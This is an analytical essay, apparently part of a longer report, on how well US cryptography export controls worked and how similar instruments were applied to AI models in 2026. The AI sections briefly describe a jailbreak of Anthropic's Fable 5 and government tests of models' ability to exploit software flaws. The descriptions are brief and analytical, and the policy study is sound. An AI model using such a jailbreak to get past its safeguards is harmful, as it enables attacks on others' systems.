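The lawsuits ended without a final ruling on whether the export rules were lawful, and the judges mostly avoided asking whether the rules worked. Many opponents thought the rules plainly did not work. In *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Wolfe (1998) disputed the assumption that foreigners depended on American encryption. Diffie and Landau also opposed the controls, but judged that the controls had succeeded for forty years. These views are easier to reconcile when the government's three aims are considered separately: to keep knowledge of cryptography from spreading, to keep strong products out of foreign hands, and to go on reading foreign communications.

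### The spread of knowledge

The government failed to keep knowledge of strong cryptography inside the United States. When NIST asked in 1997 for designs to replace the Data Encryption Standard, ten of the fifteen candidates came from outside the country, and NIST eventually chose a Belgian one. Companies were already selling products based on IDEA, a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key, and Mitsubishi had its own 128-bit cipher in Japan.

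Part of the reason is that people carry knowledge with them. The National Research Council noted that a cryptographic method can cross a border in someone's head or in a letter. One company told the council's committee that controlling technical data made little sense because foreign employees took what they knew home anyway. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) described young entrepreneurs who had trained abroad, often in the United States, and helped start an industry in their own countries.

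Secrecy lasted longer among people who had agreed to the government's terms, such as the IBM designers who kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis. Nobody has shown that the controls on outsiders slowed the field as a whole.

### Counting foreign products

Critics of the export rules wanted to show that foreigners could buy strong encryption outside the United States. In April 1993 Trusted Information Systems, an American computer security company, began counting encryption products worldwide. By December 1997 it had found 656 foreign products from 29 countries and 963 American ones.

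Hoffman and colleagues, at George Washington University and the security company Network Associates, updated the foreign part of the survey in 1999. They searched the Web, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and posted requests for information to Internet mailing lists. They found 805 products made in 35 countries. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 used a cipher stronger than DES.

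These numbers are good evidence that strong encryption was for sale outside the United States, but weak evidence of how many people used it, because the survey counted a program with a handful of customers the same as one with millions. Only about a fifth of the products definitely offered more than DES. The researchers spent three weeks looking for new products and less time checking old entries, so the total may include discontinued products.

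The growth from 656 to 805 is also hard to interpret because some of it came from better searching. Mexico's total, for example, rose from one product to six because the researchers discovered a company founded in 1996 that the earlier survey had missed. Americans for Computer Privacy, which helped fund the research, had an interest in the result, although anyone could check the published list of products.

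### Whether the foreign products were any good

At the time of the National Research Council's study, Trusted Information Systems had brochures for the more than 800 products on its list but had obtained fewer than 10 percent of the products themselves. The Council's committee found serious mistakes just by reading some of the foreign brochures and manuals. One British program accepted a key of a single character. Its manual recommended at least six, but the program used only letters and digits and ignored case, so six characters gave about 2.2 billion possible keys. A machine testing a billion keys a second could try them all in a little over two seconds. An Israeli product let the user choose an empty key and also had a "super-password" supplied by the manufacturer.

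These products used respectable ciphers badly. Their makers knew the published research but lacked the skill to build secure products from it, so the spread of that knowledge did not automatically give foreign buyers good encryption.

American products were not clearly better, however. The committee cited a magazine reviewer who knew programming but not cryptography. In less than two hours, he got into files protected by four of eight popular American programs. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average, which could mean that many of both were poor.

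In *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*, Reinsch (1996) told a Senate committee that the Commerce Department and the NSA had asked staff at 31 American embassies about local demand and had bought 28 foreign programs for the NSA to examine. A Commerce Department press release, reproduced in FAS's *Assessment of the Current and Future International Market for Software Products*, reported that some of the 28 were less secure than advertised, but did not give a number. It added that customers could not measure the strength of encryption and sometimes chose a foreign product because it was labeled as stronger. A weak foreign product could therefore take a sale from an American company without making the buyer's messages any harder for the NSA to read.

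### The case that delay worked

The officials who defended the export rules wanted only to delay strong encryption, so they cared less about how many foreign products existed than about what encryption came with the software most people used. The U.S. Department of Commerce argued that controls "can be very effective" because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography.

The Commerce Department and NSA study found that nearly all general-purpose software with encryption, such as word processors and databases, came from American companies. The great majority of these programs used keys of 40 bits or less so that the companies could export them freely. The National Research Council's committee estimated that hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download a separate encryption program, but it thought corporate customers were unlikely to rely on one.

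Netscape was selling a 128-bit version of its browser in the United States by early 1996, but most foreign users could not legally get one until the rules changed in January 2000. That gap of about four years is a rough measure of the delay the controls caused. No such estimate is possible for products that companies never built because of the controls.

One large company told the committee that it avoided writing its software in separable parts because the government might refuse permission to export it if a foreigner could swap in a stronger encryption module. Small companies without lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether. The export rules also affected software for verifying users' identities, which the government wanted to be freely available. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program of this type, removed all its encryption code to stay within the law.

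Foreign companies could undo some of the delay. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program that rerouted a browser's traffic through its own 128-bit encryption, so a European bank could protect customers who had the 40-bit version of an American browser. This helped organizations that knew about the problem and would pay to fix it, but did little for everyone else, who used whatever encryption came with their software.

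The strongest reason to doubt the delay argument is that few people wanted encryption anyway. After the rules had changed, Diffie and Landau wrote that cryptography still protected only a minuscule fraction of the world's communications. They blamed this partly on political opposition and partly on the difficulty of building encryption into communication systems, which required a large initial investment and brought little benefit until nearly everyone had it. If the export rules had been the main obstacle, encryption should have spread quickly once they were gone.

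The controls probably kept strong encryption out of mass-market software for several years, and so gave the NSA some of what it wanted. They worked because American companies dominated the market and most customers did not care enough about strong encryption to look elsewhere. They were much less effective against a foreign government or bank willing to seek it out.

### Estimates of lost sales

American companies said the rules cost them business abroad. Estimates of how much varied enormously.

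| Who made the estimate | What it measured | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| National Computer Security Association | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance | Company revenue at risk in 1993 | $6–9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | Possible lost sales of encryption products in 2000 | $3–6 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | Possible lost sales of related computer systems in 2000 | $30–60 billion |
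| Economic Strategy Institute | Losses over five years from 1998 | $35–96 billion |

The first four figures come from the National Research Council's study, whose committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Most of that uncertainty comes from deciding what to count. If a customer rejects a $10,000 computer system because its encryption is too weak, the seller loses a $10,000 sale, but the encryption may have been worth only a small part of that. Customers bought Lotus Notes to share work within a company, not for its encryption, but the program could not have competed without it.

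Lost sales were also hard to identify. A foreign customer might never invite an American company to bid, either because of the export rules or because the company's prices were too high. Customers who chose a competitor seldom explained why. The Software Publishers Association gave the committee specific cases, including a company that lost a third of its revenue because it could not export DES. Such cases show the harm was real, but nobody could add them up into a national total.

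The Economic Strategy Institute's report was the first systematic estimate of the cost by an organization outside the high-tech industry, according to its main author, Erik Olbeter. Press accounts of the report gave different figures. Gillogly (1998), in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*, relayed a newspaper's figure of at least $35 billion over five years. McCullagh (1998), in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, relayed another account that put the loss at up to $96 billion, or $140 billion with the cost of key escrow. The $35 billion and $96 billion figures may be the low and high ends of a single range.

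Even an accurate count of lost sales would overstate the cost to the country, because programmers who cannot sell their work abroad can usually do something else of value. If they would have earned $100 from the export and earn $90 from other work, the country loses $10, not $100. The Congressional Research Service (2000) reported that estimates of this smaller loss in recent years ranged from $500 million to $14 billion for all American export controls together. The Economic Strategy Institute's highest figure for encryption alone is equivalent to about $19 billion a year. The two measure different things, but the comparison suggests that the highest industry figures are a poor guide to what the nation lost.

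The government's attempt to get better data failed. The Commerce Department sent a questionnaire to about 200 companies and received 36 replies. Reinsch inferred that many companies were unwilling or unable to estimate their losses. Some may also have worried about the consequences of replying. Several companies told the National Research Council's committee in confidence that they were afraid to criticize the rules openly, because the government might then treat their next license application less favorably.

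Reinsch reported that the controls had so far had minimal effect on makers of general-purpose software, because customers chose a spreadsheet for its calculations rather than its encryption and had few foreign alternatives. Companies that sold only security products suffered more. Their customers were paying for strong security, so the companies could not weaken it for export, and many sold only in the United States.

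### Foreign competitors

The clearest case of a foreign company that profited from the export rules was Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994. A Commerce Department advisory committee, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, found that Brokat entered Internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half the European market for Internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most 10 percent of its revenue, but the export rules had given it a way into a much larger business.

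Other foreign successes are weaker evidence that the export rules helped foreign companies. Check Point, an Israeli company, led the world market for firewalls, programs that block unwanted network traffic, with a 23 percent share in 1997. But early in 1999 it earned 45 percent of its revenue in the United States. The export rules cannot explain its success there, because its American competitors could sell encryption of any strength within the country.

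The National Research Council's committee worried that foreign competitors would eventually harm American intelligence too. If customers switched to German or Israeli suppliers, the NSA would lose the detailed knowledge of products it got from export applications, and the government would have less influence over who bought them. The controls depended on American dominance of the market, which they risked weakening more the longer they lasted.

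### Weaker security for Americans

The limits on exports also left Americans and their business partners less secure. The National Research Council's committee heard about a multinational company whose customer support office in China was burgled. The intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have reduced the damage, but the export rules had made this difficult because a Chinese company owned the site. Nobody knew how common such losses were. A 1995 government report said that foreign economic spying could cost American companies billions of dollars a year, but that there was no formal way to measure the losses.

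Some of the damage appeared long after the government had loosened the rules. When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on which cipher to use. In the 1990s programmers included weak export ciphers so that American and foreign software could communicate. Many websites kept accepting these ciphers after nobody needed them. Researchers later found that an attacker could exploit this even when both sides also supported strong encryption.

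Two of these attacks, FREAK and Logjam, made browsers and websites use 512-bit public keys, the longest that the 1992 export deal had allowed. A third, DROWN, used an obsolete protocol with 40-bit export ciphers to decrypt connections made with a newer one. The export rules had not required anyone to keep the old ciphers, so those who maintained the software and websites share the blame. But the weak options existed because of the rules, and those options put Americans at risk along with everyone else.

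GEA-1, a cipher that protected data on early mobile phone networks, was much easier to break than its key length implied. The cryptanalysts who discovered this thought the weakness was unlikely to be an accident. The designers had needed a cipher that companies could export, and users had no way to detect the weakness.

### Whether the feared harm occurred

Inman had feared that foreign governments would adopt ciphers the NSA could not break, but he later told Corrigan-Gibbs that people took up the researchers' ideas much more slowly than he expected. Foreign countries encrypted less of their traffic than the NSA had projected, and the damage to national security was less dramatic than he had feared. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said: good systems eventually became available, but hardly anyone outside governments wanted them.

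Inman's account is fairly credible because he had pressed for controls and was admitting that he had overestimated the danger. But he gave no figures, and his description of the market fits the early years better than the late 1990s, when online shops needed encryption. He attributed the slow adoption to a lack of demand, not to the controls. If he is right, the NSA would have lost little in those years by leaving the researchers alone.

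Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that even people who use strong encryption often make mistakes, such as choosing bad keys, that let an intelligence agency read their messages. The NSA was usually dealing with ordinary users and imperfect software rather than the foreign government with a perfect cipher that it had feared.

The NSA later accepted much of the risk it had warned about. Diffie and Landau wrote in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the agency approved both relaxations of the export rules in 2000, although everyone expected them to make some traffic unreadable. It may have judged the loss tolerable, or seen that Congress would relax the rules if the administration did not.

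After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Senator Judd Gregg of New Hampshire called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea after several weeks. Diffie and Landau found no evidence that encryption had contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks. They thought terrorism investigators learned more from who was calling whom, and from where, than from what people said. Encrypting a conversation does not hide who is calling or from where, and investigators used this kind of information to catch al-Qaeda members who used supposedly anonymous cell phones.

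By 2014 Inman had come to share Hellman's view from the 1970s that poorly protected private computer systems were the greater danger. He said that if he could decide again, he would ask how quickly the researchers could make their systems available to protect companies' secrets as well as the government's. He gave the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter jet as an example of the harm weak security could do. But he blamed poor computer security in general as well as weak encryption, so his example does not show that the export rules caused the theft.

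### Why the results are hard to measure

Only the intelligence agencies know how much foreign traffic they could read before and after the rules changed, and they have not published the figures. Even those figures would not isolate the effect of the controls, because the NSA had other ways to read messages. It could exploit users' mistakes, and it appears to have later planted a weakness in the Dual_EC random number generator. If it kept reading a country's messages after 2000, the controls might have been unnecessary, or the NSA might have found another way to read them.

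No country offers a suitable comparison. Reinsch reported that every major producer of commercial encryption restricted exports to some extent, and that France, Russia and Israel also controlled imports or domestic use. Denmark had no controls for much of the 1990s, but Danes used the same American browsers and office programs as everyone else, with 40-bit keys. The United States did not restrict encryption at home, but Americans often got the export version too.

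Inman's claim that the harm was smaller than the NSA had predicted is therefore credible, but the harm may still have been large. The public record cannot show how much intelligence the United States gained from several years of weak encryption abroad, or whether that intelligence justified the damage to American companies and their customers.

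## The same instruments applied to AI models

In June 2026 the United States government applied to AI two of the instruments it had once used on cryptography. On June 2, President Trump ordered a voluntary review of the most capable models and gave the NSA the leading role. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to cut off foreigners' access to two models that the AI company Anthropic had already released.

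### How the NSA-led review works

The review was a response to Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Such a model can help a hospital find and fix flaws in its own systems, or help a criminal break into them. If defenders get the model first, they can fix some of the flaws before attackers start looking for them.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was meant to give defenders that head start. It required the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities within sixty days. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests measure only cyber abilities, so being able to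 help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model covered.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to thirty days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. The partners get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order calls for rules to protect the developer's secrets while the government has the model. It also disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing of AI models.

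The thirty days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order does not limit how long the stage in between can last.

An earlier draft allowed ninety days. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, Trump rejected it because he thought it would stifle innovation (*Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy*, 2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI adviser until March, reportedly persuaded him to wait and dropped his own opposition once the period was cut to thirty days. The Brennan Center doubted that thirty days would be enough. Government testers and a developer may disagree about how serious a flaw is or how to fix it, and repairs take time. Formally, a developer can release its model when the period ends, even if these issues are unresolved.

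For AI models, the order reverses the roles that the Computer Security Act of 1987 gave NIST and the NSA. The NSA's director makes the decision and only has to consult the Commerce Department, which acts through NIST. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that independent research centers with government contracts and secure facilities check the assessments. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since no such criteria exist.

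The NSA's two jobs also create a conflict here, as they did in cryptography. A model that finds flaws in American software can find them in foreign software too, which would help the NSA spy on foreign governments. In August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency wanted access to every model, though its deputy director did not name the participating companies. The order requires limits on how the government uses the models it receives. But outsiders cannot tell whether those limits would stop the NSA from using a model for espionage, because the White House has not published the framework.

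### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had met its August 1 deadline for the AI framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House met with the largest technology companies on August 4. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) then reported one of the terms, an exemption for cheaper open models, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

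This exemption covers the releases that are hardest to undo. A company can withdraw a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The exemption makes sense if cheap open models are well below the NSA's threshold, but that is impossible to check while the threshold is secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework, and that groups on both the left and the right wanted it published. Large companies that have read the rules can plan around them more easily than smaller rivals, which have to guess what the rules are.

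Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, filed a Freedom of Information Act request on August 7 for the framework, the names of the participating companies, and the legal authority for the review. It sued on September 1, according to its own account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The defendants include the Commerce and Treasury Departments and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

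The government sent 132 pages of records that month. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, received them from Protect Democracy and thought they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but on October 30 the government declared every record it had found in response exempt from disclosure. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described this as a refusal to produce key documents despite the September agreement.

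The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site, describes the thirty records:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated July 31.
- A draft executive order of May 24, also seven pages, includes a discussion of legal authority.
- The other 28 are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release.

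The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also claimed exemptions for confidential business information and for privileged advice within the government. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

The case for secrecy is stronger for the tests than for the procedure. A developer who knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. An adversary would seem to gain less from learning how long a review takes or whether a company can contest the result.

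The list's earliest message to a company is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework. The government was therefore clearing companies' early customers before it had finished writing the rules for doing so.

The only record the government cited on its legal authority is the draft order of May 24, which includes discussion between the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). The public doesn't know what the government's lawyers concluded, just as it didn't at first know the conclusions of OLC's 1978 opinion on ITAR.

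### Comparison with the Study Group's plan

The Study Group's 1981 plan is the closest precedent for the AI review. In both, the NSA looks at private work before the public does, and whoever did the work may decline. The table's terms for the AI review come from the executive order, and the unpublished framework may add to them.

| | Study Group plan, 1981 | Executive Order 14409, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
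| What the NSA reviews | Papers in research areas it has announced | AI models above a classified threshold |
| Who else may have the work | A journal could receive the paper at the same time | The government goes before other trusted partners |
| Time limit | None fixed, but the NSA promised a prompt answer | Up to 30 days |
| Reasons owed | An explanation "to the extent feasible" | None, though agencies share assessments "as appropriate" |
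| Appeal | A five-member committee that could only advise | None |
| Power to compel | None | None |

The 1981 plan gave authors more formal protection than the order gives AI developers, who have no committee to turn to if they disagree with the NSA. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

The fixed thirty-day period is better for the developer than the terms in 1981, when the NSA had no firm deadline. It may still be a heavy burden for a company whose rivals release new models every few months, whereas simultaneous submission was almost no burden for a cryptographer.

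The NSA can also learn more from a finished model than it could from a paper or from a grant proposal like the one that led to RSA. Its testers can measure how well the model finds and exploits flaws. They may miss abilities that users discover later, but they are examining what the company plans to release.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The government had written export controls for AI models before June 2026 but never enforced them. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that set new limits on chips and required a license for some model weights. In the rule's official Federal Register summary, BIS described the controls as necessary for national security and foreign policy.

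The rule added model weights to the Commerce Control List, which already covered commercial encryption. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, it applied to models whose developers keep the weights private and whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need just over three years to do that many. BIS also claimed authority over some weights produced abroad with American technology. It warned American cloud companies to be careful about training an advanced model for a foreign firm's American subsidiary and then handing over the weights.

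The rule did not control weights that were freely available to the public, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. It also left out closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because an adversary could download the better one. A company might therefore have needed a license to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to post them on the Internet.

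The encryption rules of January 2000 treated published source code almost as leniently, and there were good reasons for exempting openly released AI models. Requiring a license to publish would have raised the constitutional questions left unresolved by Bernstein's and Junger's lawsuits, and it would not have affected the open-weight models already in circulation. But the exemption meant that the rule protected mainly against theft and private transfers, and the government could not use it to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model openly.

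On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, and BIS said it would not enforce the rule. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes that the rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights.

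### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse and had given a smaller group access to Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed.

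Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that day, including Americans. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), a critique of the policy, says the company could not sort its users by nationality in real time. A rule about foreigners determined what Americans could use, as it had with the 40-bit software of the 1990s.

The order also went further than the 2025 rule, which covered transfers of model weights. Anthropic's customers had access only to a hosted model, and the government treated that access as subject to export controls.

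*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to businesses, calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, also calls the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic said the letter cited national security authorities but did not name a particular law. The Brennan Center attributed the order to BIS's general power over exports of sensitive technology.

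Greenberg Traurig explained the rule's reach inside the United States through the concept of a deemed export, under which giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as exporting it. ITAR had the same reach in the 1970s. The concept is harder to apply to AI because software often calls a model automatically. A company with a foreign employee might break the rule if its sales program passed that employee's question to Fable 5, even if nobody had deliberately chosen the model. Greenberg Traurig advised its clients to find every such connection and be ready to block it.

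### The security concern and Anthropic's answer

Most of what is publicly known about the government's evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing it down. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The Brennan Center reported that another company had apparently told them about it.

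According to Anthropic, the method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the model found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak, and that defenders used this ability every day.

Anthropic distinguished this from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It said that nobody had found one for Fable 5, although its own staff, outside testers, the British government's AI Security Institute and the U.S. government had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before release. It expected someone to find one eventually and relied on monitoring to catch attacks, which is why it kept customers' data for thirty days. It argued that no company could release a new model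 if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall it.

The comparison with other models is the strongest part of this answer, because recalling Fable 5 would protect nobody from an attacker who could get the same help elsewhere. Companies made the same argument about foreign encryption products in the 1990s. But the comparison covers only the demonstration Anthropic saw. Officials might have known that the method worked on more serious flaws, and a model as capable as Mythos without its safeguards could help an attacker a great deal. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who opposed the order, thought this concern deserved a fair hearing.

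Export law was a poor tool for dealing with jailbreaks, however. An American criminal could use one as easily as a foreign criminal, but the order covered only foreigners. It affected American users because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign ones. The order also covered people whose work could have made the model safer. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading AI companies at up to 70 percent. Some of those people are American citizens, whom the order did not cover, but it still shut many engineers out of their own company's best models.

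The June order may also have had a political motive. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power. The Brennan Center noted questions about whether this dispute had influenced the June order, and the administration's allies denied that it had. Because the letter gave no details, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did, which is the problem Judge Fletcher saw in licenses for speech.

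### The reversal

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, after eighteen days. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the department had reviewed the security concerns and that Anthropic had worked with the government. The reversal does not show who had been right, because the department may have decided that the danger was small, or Anthropic may have reduced it.

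Foreign competitors used the episode in their advertising. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model and promoted it as available across borders. The Japanese company Sakana offered a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser took these releases as responses to the order. The marketing clearly was, but training a frontier model takes much longer than a day, so the models must already have been well under way. Any lasting damage would be to foreign customers' willingness to depend on American companies, and eighteen days is too short to measure that.

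### Whether companies can refuse the review

After the June 12 order, any developer that considered refusing the voluntary NSA-led review knew that the government might restrict its model anyway. The Brennan Center pointed out that the Commerce Department acted before the review's classified tests could have been ready, although the executive order had given the department only a consulting role.

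Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but said it was limiting the release at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this bad news. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the partners as vetted by the government. On July 8, the news site Axios reported that the administration had allowed OpenAI to release the model broadly.

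The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. It is certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic, which is very likely but doesn't prove that OpenAI would otherwise have refused. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise called the review mandatory in practice. Xerox was in a similar position when it dropped Merkle's paper in 1989.

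The export order is legally compatible with the executive order's promise not to require licenses, although the Center for American Progress also sees the two as a stark contradiction. The promise only prevents officials from using the section on model review as authority for licensing, and another section preserves departments' existing powers. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model under export law without violating the executive order. As a result, the promise protects developers much less than it first appears to.

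In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress's article, so the two criticisms are not independent.

### Other precedents, and a power to block releases

People who argued about these measures used several precedents. Mark and Scher had already used the encryption lawsuits in 2025 to work out what a licensing law for AI would need. The LessWrong post used the term "prior restraint", the doctrine Bernstein had relied on. Graylin and Rosenwasser compared the June order to American controls on advanced chips, which they consider a failure. They rejected any comparison with enriched uranium because a deployed model is a service that many people depend on. But their main argument was the one software companies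 had made about encryption, that customers who can't rely on American products will buy foreign ones.

In an essay published in June 2026, shortly before the order against his company, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported mandatory testing before release, modelled on drug regulation, with government power to block unsafe models. Graylin and Rosenwasser called this a reversal of Anthropic's long-standing position. After losing access to its own models, Anthropic still said, in its statement of June 12, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

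Few of the academic cryptographers would have agreed to anything similar. Davida opposed even voluntary review, and the rest of the Study Group rejected a compulsory system. The cryptographers were defending papers, which have stronger legal protection than a commercial service. They also doubted that their work was dangerous, whereas Anthropic had warned about what Mythos could do. A licensing system may also burden a large company less than its smaller competitors.

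Anthropic's position is closer to Inman's, since his bill would also have combined a power to restrict with legal safeguards. The Center for American Progress now wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict AI models, subject to public disclosure and court review. Inman asked for a law in 1979 as head of the NSA, and the researchers opposed him. The request in 2026 came from a company under restriction, while the government relied on existing export powers and a framework it would not publish.

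## Which conclusions carry over from cryptography to AI

Wallerstein doubted that the NSA's voluntary review would work in other fields, where he thought the government would find it far harder to judge what a single paper meant for national security. His doubts suggest three conditions to check for AI: a small community of researchers who mostly work together, a competent agency that uses the technology itself, and few troublesome papers. How well AI meets these conditions depends largely on whether the government reviews research papers or finished models.

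### Wallerstein's conditions today

AI has far more researchers than cryptography had. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimated how many people could help advance the most capable models. The estimates range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting all software engineers and chip company employees. Scher considered tens of thousands a reasonable figure, which is several hundred times the size of cryptography in 1982. Cryptographers then wrote about two papers each per year. If 20,000 AI researchers did the same, reviewers would receive about 110 papers a day. The NSA handled about 46 in its first year and a half of reviewing papers.

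Finished models are much easier to track. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of how countries depend on foreign AI, reports that the fifty top-ranked general-purpose models all come from the United States or China. An American reviewer would therefore deal with a few companies, although they are rivals rather than colleagues.

The NSA is clearly competent to test a model's hacking ability, and it uses such skills itself. Other government bodies have shown they can do this quickly. On July 23, 2026, British and American government institutes published a preliminary assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, seven days after its developer announced the model. Judging where research will lead is harder. The NSA failed to see where Rivest's grant proposal would lead, even though the proposal was in its own specialty. Scher concedes that the later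 effects of research are inherently difficult to predict.

Dangerous results are also more common in AI. The NSA objected to only two of the first 46 cryptography papers it reviewed. But an AI model that can repair software can usually find flaws in it too, so general progress makes every new model better at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski cite tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which, over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. If the NSA kept its threshold for objecting fixed, every new frontier model would soon exceed it.

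By Wallerstein's standard, a review of AI models could work while there are few models, but a voluntary review of AI papers probably could not.

### How the two fields compare

| Feature | Cryptography, 1975–2000 | AI in 2026 | What this means for controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Small programs that ran on any computer | Large files that need expensive chips to run | Published copies are still impossible to recall, but fewer people can use them |
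| Cost of building | One programmer could do it | A frontier model needs thousands of scarce chips | Controls on chips can work where controls on software did not |
| Effect of wide release | Mostly protected users | Helps attackers and defenders | The case for some control is stronger |
| Who keeps secrets | The government | Mostly companies | Secrecy meets less resistance but follows commercial interests |
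| Foreign supply | Hundreds of products from 35 countries | Strong alternatives come mainly from China | Foreign supply still undermines controls, but an agreement needs fewer countries |

### Kimi K3 and the ease of copying

On July 27, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot published all 2.8 trillion weights of its Kimi K3 model. Anyone may download, modify and run it (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which a one-gigabit connection could download in about three and a half hours. No government can now collect the copies, as was the case with PGP in 1991.

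Moonshot's release shows that the United States cannot keep strong models out of circulation just by restricting American ones. Moonshot built the model itself, so the release is not evidence that American weights leak. The model is more like the Swiss cipher IDEA, a foreign substitute, than like PGP, which left the United States despite the export rules.

Kimi K3 was not a full substitute for the best American models, however. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the British and American assessment:

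- One test asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, up from 24 percent for the previous best open-weight model. It never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.
- Another test simulated a company network that an expert would need about twenty hours to break through. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten.

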